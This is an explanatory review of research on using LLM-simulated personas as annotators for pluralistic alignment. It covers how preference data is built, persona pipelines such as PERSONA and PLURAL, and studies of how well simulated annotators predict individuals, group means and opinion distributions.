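# Can LLM-simulated personas stand in for diverse human annotators in pluralistic alignment?

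## What would a simulated annotator replace?

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems reflect or serve many differing human values instead of one average preference. It requires judgments from many kinds of people. These normally come from annotators, who label text or choose between AI responses to produce data for training and testing models. Recruiting annotators takes time and money, and crowdwork platforms reach some groups poorly, so some researchers propose simulated annotators. A simulated annotator is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, that is given a description of a person, called a persona, and asked for the label or preference that such a person would give. A persona can range from a few demographic facts to a full interview.

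Whether the substitution works depends on what the human annotators were contributing in the first place.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

Much of the data consists of preference pairs, each containing two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would score a response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model to raise the probability of the preferred response in each pair relative to the rejected one.

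Suppose ten annotators compare two answers to a question about moving an ageing parent into a care home. Answer A stresses the adult child's own life and answer B stresses family duty. Seven prefer A and three prefer B. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score r and converts the gap between the scores into the probability that a random annotator prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

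The best fit to the ten votes is a 0.7 probability of preferring A, which means A's score is higher than B's by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The size of that gap still reflects the split in the votes. But A now scores higher than B for everybody, so the harder the next step of training pushes the language model towards high scores, the closer it comes to giving everybody A. The scores also don't show who the three people who preferred B were. They might be three scattered individuals or every member of one religious community in the sample.

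*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) traces the problem to RLHF's assumption that a model should fit the "average" human preference, which treats variation between people as noise. Often the data cannot show this variation. Anthropic's HH dataset contains 169,352 comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) reports that it had 115 annotators but only one per prompt, so it cannot show how annotators would split on the same prompt.

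### Three forms of pluralism, three targets

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, where "reasonable" covers any answer that a significant part of the population would accept or that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it. On the care home, it would set out both A and B. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable.
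- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully takes on a given perspective on request, and so answers from the standpoint of family duty when a user wants that.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. Over many runs it would give A about 70% of the time and B about 30%.

Each form of pluralism has a weakness noted in the same paper. Overton pluralism can create false balance, and steering by a broad attribute can produce stereotypes. Distributional pluralism reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, and someone has to choose which population to match.

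That choice matters, as a hypothetical case in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows. Two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall figure of 50% exactly.

A simulated annotator could aim to reproduce any of three things. The first is a single person's label, such as the one annotator number eight chose. The second is the group mean, which is the average of a group's judgments on an item, such as the share who find a comment toxic. The third is the response distribution, which is how the group's answers spread over the options, minority answers included. The mean determines the distribution on a yes-or-no item but not on a five-point scale, where a group split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same mean as a group that agrees on 3.

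Success on one target is weak evidence of success on the others. A simulation of the ten annotators could match the distribution exactly, with seven votes for A and three for B, but give all three B votes to people who chose A. Six of the ten labels would then be wrong. Whether simulated annotators count as accurate therefore depends on which target a study measured, so any accuracy figure should be reported with its target.

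### The human data

Three public datasets show what human annotators supply when researchers set out to record disagreement.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) draws on 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. They first described their background and values in a survey. They then talked with chatbots, partly about things they valued and partly about things people around them dispute, and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

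The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven among those in Africa. In the US sample, even the best-liked model would be a participant's top choice only 45% of the time against three random others. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different groups pick the model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the whole population was higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white people were worse off, which is an example of the seven-to-three problem in real data.

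PRISM's sample is less globally diverse than its 75 countries suggest. The US and the UK each have a census-matched sample with a quota of at least 300 people, and participants from all other countries make up the rest. All participants speak English, and the sample leans White, Western and educated.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) covers safety instead of general preference. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, each with far more ratings than the usual three to five. One part has 990 conversations and 173 raters from the US and India, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. The other has 350 conversations, each rated by all 123 members of a US pool. The researchers later excluded 19 of those 123 raters for careless work.

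On those 350 conversations, the crowd's majority label differed from a safety expert's label 34% of the time. In nearly all of these cases, the expert saw a danger and most of the crowd did not. Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. By two of three measures, White raters agreed most and multiracial raters least, while by the third, Latine raters agreed most. A simulation that gave every group the same spread of opinion would miss these differences. DICES covers only two countries, and its categories are coarse, with two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. *SimBench* (2025), one of several later benchmarks of accuracy, uses DICES ratings to test simulated people.

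Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built Community Alignment after finding that the usual way of sampling responses for such datasets often leaves out some values. They showed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India sets of four chatbot responses, written to differ in values, and compared their choices with what 21 models wrote for the same prompts. People's choices ranged widely from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. The models' English responses were almost all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of human preferences. When the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no traditional response, or none that stressed security.

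Annotators, whether human or simulated, can only choose among the responses they are shown, so replacing the people who choose does not widen the range of responses. To widen it, Zhang and colleagues instructed one model to write four responses together and represent diverse values in them. The resulting dataset holds 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which makes disagreements like the seven-to-three split visible. The dataset includes nobody from outside the five countries, and only a subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

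### Silicon samples

This kind of data is expensive. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, a total of nearly £16,000 before other costs, and Community Alignment paid $28 to $90 an hour. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) ran one of the simulated surveys in *Out of One, Many* for $29.

They called their method silicon sampling. A silicon sample is a set of model-generated survey answers, one for each persona in a simulated population. The researcher draws backstories b from a population whose make-up is known, asks the model for an answer to each, and adds up the results:

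P(answer) = Σ_b P(b) × P_model(answer | b)

If 60% of a population fits one backstory and 40% another, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, the estimate for the population is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public, so a model's unprompted answers reflect the wrong mix of backgrounds. Weighting by P(b) corrects this by taking the share of each backstory from a proper survey. The probability of each answer given a backstory still comes from the model, and if it is wrong, correct population shares will not fix it.

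Argyle and colleagues used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how well a model mirrors the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in real groups, and proposed four criteria for it:

1. Readers cannot tell the model's answers from human ones.
2. Readers can infer the persona's background from the answers.
3. The answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
4. The answers show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data does.

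They set no numerical thresholds.

Their best-known result is dated, since it concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. They built backstories from real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running US election survey, and recorded how likely the model was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with the Republican candidate. The simulated respondents gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the two-party vote in 2016, compared with 47.7% among the real respondents. The correlation between simulated and reported votes was 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020.

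These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. The backstories included party and ideology, which nearly determine the vote for most Americans. Among strong partisans the correlation was 0.99 or higher. Among pure independents it was 0.02 in 2020, and the simulated vote matched the real one 53% of the time, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. But an annotator's choice between two chatbot responses probably has no predictor as strong as party, which would make it more like an independent's vote than a partisan's. Argyle and colleagues aimed to simulate the response distribution of a group, and did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual. Later datasets such as PERSONA and PLURAL applied the idea to feedback for training models.

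Economists and psychologists have debated the same substitution. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, treat a language model as *Homo silicus*, a stand-in that researchers can give preferences and information and then observe. They recommend it mainly for piloting experiments and still want the results confirmed with real people. All three have a financial interest in a company whose software runs such simulations. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and average human ratings. Because models capture averages better than variation, the researchers expected them to supplement human participants and probably never fully replace them. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, in an account published by QUT, an Australian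 university, warn that such outputs create "illusions of understanding".

### Model opinions with and without a persona

Silicon sampling depends on how the model answers for each backstory, and two sets of survey questions from 2023 tested this on many more topics than voting. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 Pew Research Center questions put to Americans, and compared nine models with 60 demographic groups. Without a persona, most models differed from the general public about as much as Democrats differ from Republicans on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthy people, and all nine models represented people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Almost none of OpenAI's own crowdworkers were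 over 65, so a gap in the human data may have carried over into the models that would replace human annotators.

The most heavily trained of the nine models, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers came close to the most common view among liberals but did not reflect the views of liberals who disagreed. Santurkar and colleagues then told the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to those of the assigned group, but models that had represented some groups better than others still did.

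Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same across countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested one model, from Anthropic, and its answers were closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring its answers closer to those of people who speak these languages. Naming a country in the prompt did shift its answers towards that country's on average, but its answers to individual questions could still be far off. In the survey, about 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42.1% called it morally acceptable. By default, the model mostly answered that it depends on the situation, and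 chose "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, it chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "morally acceptable" 0.5% of the time. The prompt had replaced the model's default answer with an outsider's idea of a Russian one, a kind of error that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson later studied in detail.

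## How are personas turned into feedback for training a model?

A silicon sample yields survey answers, but RLHF and DPO need preference pairs. Two pipelines produce these pairs from personas. In the 2024 pipeline, a language model guesses the preference from a description. The 2026 pipeline uses survey grounding, where the preference follows from a real person's survey answers.

### Guessing from a description

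In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 personas so that researchers could test alignment methods repeatedly without recruiting anyone. They sampled traits such as age, ancestry and income from US census microdata, which record individual people's answers, and used GPT-4 to remove the roughly 8.5% of combinations that made no sense. They took personality scores from published statistics, and quirks and core values from a hand-made list. GPT-4 then filled in the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle. Each persona is described by up to 33 attributes.

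One of the paper's example personas is a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who is a liberal Democrat and likes gardening. Another is a ten-year-old girl, listed as too young to have political views.

The prompts came from PRISM, the human dataset described earlier. Castricato and colleagues kept 3,868 of them, mostly by asking GPT-4 which would divide opinion, and matched them with personas at random. Each match then goes through four steps:

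1. GPT-4 answers the prompt without seeing the persona.
2. GPT-4 reads the persona and criticises the answer from that person's point of view.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer accordingly, without mentioning the persona's traits.
4. The dataset records the rewrite as preferred and the first answer as rejected.

Suppose the pipeline matches the retired manager with the question about moving an ageing parent into a care home. Her persona doesn't mention care homes, so GPT-4 has to infer her view from the other details. It might stress family duty because she is Filipino, or independence because she is liberal and outgoing. The pipeline records whichever it picks as her preference. It produced 200 pairs for each persona, or 317,200 in total, half for training and half for testing.

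None of these steps involves choosing between two responses. Castricato and colleagues tested the assumption behind step 4 separately by having GPT-4 play the persona and choose, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. GPT-4 had also written both responses, so this result is mostly evidence that it is consistent with itself. It may also have favored the rewrite for being shorter. The instructions for step 2 state that the persona prefers short answers and will "hate" long ones, and those for step 3 require a rewrite shorter than the original. If GPT-4 complied, all 1,586 personas prefer the shorter answer, and a model could fit much of the data just by writing shorter answers.

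### What the human check measured

Castricato and colleagues also recruited 80 people through Prolific, an online platform for finding study participants. Each person answered ten questions while imitating one of 20 personas. The researchers told them to choose as the persona would and to ignore their own preferences. Four people imitated each persona, and the researchers took the majority answer of three of them.

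The researchers compared these choices with the models' choices using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each picks each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If both annotators pick the rewrite half the time, p_e is 0.5, and agreement on nine items out of ten gives a kappa of 0.8. If both pick the rewrite 90% of the time, p_e rises to 0.82, and the same level of agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

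GPT-4's kappas were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. With ten questions and an expected chance agreement (p_e) of 0.5, those two values correspond to eight and nine matching answers. The paper is inconsistent about how the models rank, since it describes Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large as agreeing with people more than GPT-4 did.

A larger problem is that GPT-4 was compared with participants who were guessing a persona's answers and might not share its background. A young participant and GPT-4 could both read that a persona is 73, Filipino and Christian, both conclude that she would reject the care home, and score a perfect kappa, regardless of what 73-year-old Filipino Americans think about care homes. The check shows that models and outsiders imagine a person similarly, but not that real people of that description would agree with either, and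 outsiders' imitations can differ from members' own answers. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback may not match real preferences, and that models may be worse at playing marginalised groups.

### When the persona doesn't settle the answer

When a persona contains nothing on a topic, the preferences generated for it can contradict each other. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) encountered this problem while generating preferences for 1,500 personas built from age, gender and location. A persona with no dietary details might prefer vegan cakes in one comparison and steakhouses in another. When a description was too vague, *FSPO* had a model such as GPT-4o choose at random and add a matching detail to the persona, so that later choices would agree with it.

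The added preference made the labels far more consistent. Their average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, fell from 0.64 nats, close to a fair coin's 0.69, to 0.13. But the preference itself is still random, even if the persona then follows it consistently.

For some purposes this does no harm. Singh and colleagues used the data to train a small model to infer a user's tastes from a few examples, then tested it on 50 real people. Each participant chose between some pairs of responses and then judged answers to new questions. They preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a conventionally fine-tuned model 72% of the time. This is better evidence than the imitation check, because the participants were judging for themselves. But it supports a narrower use, since the model learned from the personas only how to infer preferences, and the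 real users still supplied their own. The researchers also excluded questions about values in favour of topics like travel, so the result is weak evidence about the disputes that pluralistic alignment is meant to handle.

Later studies can treat such labels as human. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget for human labels when a model supplies the rest. It reports that human labels for 20% of comparisons close 75 to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone. But the "human" labels in these training experiments are synthetic preferences from Roleplay, the persona dataset built by Singh and colleagues, so the result shows how well one model's labels can correct another's.

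### From survey answers to preference pairs

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from values that people reported in the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that concern how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing. They dropped questions such as how often someone attends religious services, because the answers don't indicate what an AI should recommend. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

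Two stages turn the answers into training data:

1. A language model receives one respondent's demographic details and answers to one group of questions. It writes five triplets, each made up of a question the person might ask an AI, a preferred response that fits the survey answers and a rejected response that goes against them.
2. A second prompt expands each response into a longer, chatbot-like reply that takes the same position.

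The pipeline picks at random from three models to reduce the effect of any one model's tendencies. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 triplets in total, although multiplying 2,000 people by 41 groups by five triplets gives 410,000.

One triplet is based on the survey answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties. In the scenario, her coworkers are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month at their factory, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred response advises her not to join and to report the dangers through official channels, while the rejected response argues that the workers are stronger together. Her survey answers determined which side the preferred response takes, but the models generated the factory, the accidents and the arguments, and she never saw either response. Someone who disapproves of unofficial strikes in general might still join one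 after two accidents, so using real survey answers still leaves some guesswork about how a person's values apply to a specific case.

The data keeps much of what the survey recorded. Agarwal and colleagues read 50 triplets and found that 98% were faithful to the respondent's answers, though one placed a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. A classifier choosing among five countries identified a respondent's country from the triplets 78.0% of the time, compared with 89.4% from the survey answers and 20% by chance. The data also kept almost all of the differences among people within a country.

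### Moving a model towards a country's average

To see whether a model could learn these values, Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared each version with its country's profile in GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers that scores 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness. Each version answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7. The error is the average gap over the nine dimensions d:

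error = (1/9) Σ_d |model's mean score on d − country's score on d|

This measures how close a model comes to the group mean, and managers represent the whole country. The error fell in all five countries, by 15.7% in Japan at the low end and 27.7% in India at the high end. In India it fell from 1.304 to 0.943, so the trained model was still almost a point off on a seven-point scale.

Demographic prompting reduced the error much less than training did. Telling the untrained model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Even putting the country's nine GLOBE scores into the prompt, which effectively gives the model the correct answers, often failed to help. But training helped less on two Qwen models, tested only for Brazil, where it reduced the error by 6.7% and 6.0%.

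The researchers then asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare responses without knowing which model had written them. Evaluators chose the PLURAL-trained model's response over the untrained model's with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the result in Brazil was not significant. When the comparison was with a model trained on the human preferences in Community Alignment, the probability was 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil, and only India's result was significant. The evaluators in India and Brazil were mostly young men.

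The evaluators chose which response was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They also marked which one fitted their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues report only the first answer, arguing that such a small sample cannot show what a population prefers. The evaluation therefore tests whether responses match people's idea of their national norm, which is different from what they want from a chatbot. One Japanese evaluator wrote that society there emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression, so the more typical response may well be the worse one for them.

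### Invented personas against recorded answers

Agarwal and colleagues also ran their pipeline on personas from Persona Hub to test whether it needed the survey. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) built this collection at the Chinese company Tencent and described it in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They showed a language model web pages and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each text. A clinical guideline on injections produced a paediatric nurse. To reach people less visible on the web, they then asked who was close to each persona, which led from the nurse to a chronically ill child. After removing near-duplicates, they had just over a billion personas, most one or two sentences long. They released 200,000 at first and another 370 million in February 2025.

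Agarwal and colleagues trained one model on 5,000 triplets from personas and another on 5,000 triplets from Indian survey respondents. For the first model, they used the roughly 1,300 personas containing the string "india", which also occurs in "Indiana".

| Training data for India | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| Persona Hub, 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | −18.1% |
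| PLURAL, all Indian triplets | 0.943 | −27.7% |

Invented personas from Persona Hub reduced the error, but personas based on survey respondents reduced it more than twice as much with the same amount of data. The most likely reason is that a persona such as "paediatric nurse" doesn't specify the person's values, so the model has to infer them. But the survey respondents were also a representative sample of Indians, unlike the Persona Hub personas, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from each difference. It also covers only one country and one base model.

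Persona Hub was built to make synthetic data more varied, and many of its uses do not require the personas to resemble real people. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the training of an open model, used about 250,000 of the personas to write prompts, including maths and coding problems. A maths problem about a removal van can be useful whether or not real drivers resemble the persona behind it. *BhashaKritika* (2025) used the collection to generate pretraining text for Indian languages. The resemblance matters more in *Personas with Attitudes* (2024), which used the personas as simulated annotators of toxic comments, and *Polypersona* (2025), which used them to produce survey responses.

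Newer collections try to match real populations. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* covers ten countries, from 300,000 personas for Belgium to 21 million for India, and follows each country's demographic and geographic statistics. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive, and a release of one million.

*Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity* (2026), an audit of NVIDIA's Korean personas, argues that matching a population's total for each trait is not enough, because the combinations of traits can still be wrong. For example, a collection can contain the right number of women and the right number of welders but far too many women who weld. Real data rarely shows how common such combinations are, because each existing dataset holds only some of the information about a person, as *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*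 (2025) points out. One remedy is to select personas so that their questionnaire results match those of real people. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025) does this, and it reduced the mismatch by 49.8% with one model and 45.1% with another.

Researchers often don't say whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies published at leading AI and language-technology venues between 2023 and April 2025. Only 22 (35%) discussed whether their personas were representative. Twenty-seven (43%) aimed at an undifferentiated "general population", and about half named no demographic attribute in their main text. Gender appeared in 25 studies, disability in five and sexual orientation in three. The review includes the PERSONA paper, which does name its population, the United States. Human evaluation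 is also limited outside English. According to *PersonaFactory* (2026), multilingual persona datasets either report no human evaluation or cover a single region, and its own study of nine languages mostly had one volunteer rater per language.

### Differences that training removes

Models trained on data that preserves the differences between countries may not differ as much as the countries do. Agarwal and colleagues found that the five countries' GLOBE profiles were 0.494 points apart on average. The five models trained for those countries were only 0.089 points apart, about 18% of the distance between the countries.

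The earlier gains are real, but only part of them can be specific to a country. The Indian model's error fell by 0.361 points, several times the average distance between the five trained models, so most of the change must have been common to all five. A model trained for another country might have scored nearly as well on India's profile.

The training method accounts for some of the lost variation. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the preferred responses and ignores the rejected ones, kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the same data and 30% after two. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the data contains more variation than DPO retains.

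These figures concern differences between countries. The researchers checked that their data preserved disagreement within each country, but they scored the trained models only on averages. When Brazilian respondents disagree about strikes, a single Brazilian model with no information about who is asking has the same seven-to-three problem.

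## How accurately do simulated annotators predict human judgments?

Simulated annotators often predict a group's average judgment about as well as a handful of its members would. They predict individuals' judgments poorly and usually understate how much group members disagree.

### Individuals

A persona helps predict someone's label only if people who fit the persona tend to label things alike. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how far this is true in ten datasets of subjective labels for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. They fitted a regression that predicted each label from the text and from what the dataset recorded about the annotator, mostly demographics and sometimes attitudes. The annotator's characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance in labels. In a US election survey, similar information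 explained 72% of the variance in the 2012 presidential vote, so Argyle and colleagues' success with votes is weak evidence that personas can predict annotators' labels.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old, but the regression describes people, so a better model would not change it. The regression ignores combinations of traits, so the true limit is somewhat higher. Hu and Collier also gave models personas and asked them election-survey questions. One of the best models explained 81% as much variance as the regression did. On questions where the regression explained less than 10% of the variance, as it does for most labelling tasks, the models often explained none.

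Training on real labels doesn't solve this. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei et al., 2025) combined five datasets, including DICES, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's label. The input to one version was only the text, while other versions added the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an ID number, or both. For annotators who appeared in the training data, demographics improved the predictions, but the ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID helped little more. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

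The gain for familiar annotators came mainly from people with a unique combination of traits. If the data contains only one Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description works like an ID number. The model learns how this one man labels texts, which doesn't help it predict how another man who fits the description would label them.

A longer description might do better. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views. To simulate a participant, they put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The model and the participant both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, and the researchers compared their answers.

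The study's best-known figure is that these agents were 85% as accurate as the participants themselves. This is a ratio. The agents gave the participant's answer 69% of the time, and participants who took the survey again two weeks later repeated their own answer 81% of the time:

normalised accuracy = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85

The agents still got almost a third of the answers wrong. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71 on the same measure, 0.14 lower than agents given a two-hour interview with that person.

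In a later version of the paper, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. Its accuracy was about 60% with demographics, 69% with the interview and 73% with the interview plus the person's answers to other surveys, while participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time. With interviews alone, the newer model did hardly better than the one from 2024, although the scored questions may not be exactly the same. The amount of information about the person now seems to limit accuracy more than the model's capability does. But in five economic games, no simulation predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice, even with more information.

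*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of "digital twins", models prompted with a real person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and had each twin answer the same questions. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 0.83.

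| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers made no significant difference to accuracy compared with demographics alone. They did raise the correlation to 0.20, which is still weak. This correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, produced similar results.

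The two studies' accuracy figures are not comparable, because Park and colleagues counted exact matches. The questions also differed. Park and colleagues estimated that participants had directly answered about one in ten of the survey questions in their interviews, and that the answers to about four in ten more could be inferred. Peng and colleagues asked about material that participants had never seen. Judging a new chatbot response is closer to that task, so their weaker results are probably the better guide.

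The money and time required are another obstacle. Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, and the interview alone took longer than PRISM's whole task. Interviewing people to simulate their labels makes sense only if the agents are reused many times, as Park and colleagues also suggest.

### Group means

Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average, so a model that predicts individuals poorly may still predict the group mean well. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, treat the group mean as an unknown number that both people and models try to estimate. If someone averages k estimates, the expected squared error is:

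error = b² + cV + (1 − c)V / k

Here b is the bias, or average error, of the estimates, V is the variance of a single estimate, and c is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Only the last term shrinks as k grows.

Suppose 30% of a group find a comment toxic. A randomly chosen member's yes-or-no label is an unbiased estimate of that share, but its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Averaging k independent labels reduces the expected squared error to 0.21/k. A model that always gives the same wrong estimate has no variance, so all of its error is bias.

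| Estimate of the group mean | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 person's label | 0.21 |
| 2 people's labels | 0.105 |
| 5 people's labels | 0.042 |
| 50 people's labels | 0.0042 |
| Model that is always off by 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Model that is always off by 0.4 | 0.16 |

The model that is off by 0.2 is about as accurate as five people and far less accurate than fifty. The one that is off by 0.4 is more accurate than one person but less accurate than two. Calling either model a thousand times and averaging the results would not help, because every call has the same bias.

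Amin and colleagues asked models to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 online comments toxic. They compared the estimates with ratings from at least 50 members of the relevant group per comment. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Models also estimated a group's opinion more accurately than individual people did, even people who belonged to the group.

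Three to five labels from one group is more than most datasets have, since they have only three to five ratings per item from all groups together. Many items have at most one label from a given minority, and a model's estimate could well be more accurate. The digital twins gave a similar result. Their mean answer was on average 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from sampling ten people. That slightly overstates the twins' accuracy, since 1/0.35² is about eight people.

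The advantage depends on the bias being small, and Amin and colleagues found several cases where it grows. On the DICES safety ratings, one model's error rose steadily as the target group became more specific and was generally higher for less common racial groups. People also did better than most models at predicting how non-binary people's judgments of a comment would differ from men's. These results suggest that the bias is larger for groups about which the training data contains little, or mainly stereotypes.

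Explicit reasoning could add bias too. When Amin and colleagues turned on models' reasoning modes, the estimates for non-binary people became less accurate. The reasoning traces suggest that the models shifted from estimating how many people would call a comment toxic to deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity. This shift can help or hurt accuracy, depending on whether a model's estimates were already too high or too low.

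Naming a group in the prompt does not reliably reduce the bias either. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' ratings of offensiveness and politeness with the average ratings of different groups. Without a persona, all nine were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. Asking how a Black person would rate the text brought GPT-3.5 closer to Black annotators on offensiveness but made no difference to GPT-4. It made both models worse on politeness.

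### Response distributions

A model's low variance helps when estimating a mean but hurts when estimating the spread of opinion. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%. In 200 separate calls, it chose A every time. When they asked for the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

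The reason lies in how a model picks its next word. It gives each option a score, and the odds between the top two depend on the gap between their scores and on the temperature T, a setting that controls randomness:

odds = e^(gap / T)

At a temperature of 1, a model splits 70/30 between two answers when their log-probabilities differ by about 0.85, as with the reward model's scores. On some of Jang and colleagues' tasks the gap was more than 14, which makes the odds over a million to one. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting is 2. Asking the model to describe the distribution avoids this problem because the whole distribution is then one answer, and the model only has to give the answer it finds most likely.

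Instruction training makes the collapse worse. Jang and colleagues measured the share of answers that would have to change for a model's output to match the target distribution. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every stage of its training, this share rose from 24% before instruction training to 32%, 41% and 44% after the three stages that followed. Amin and colleagues found that instruction training cut the variance of models' estimates about tenfold but generally increased their bias.

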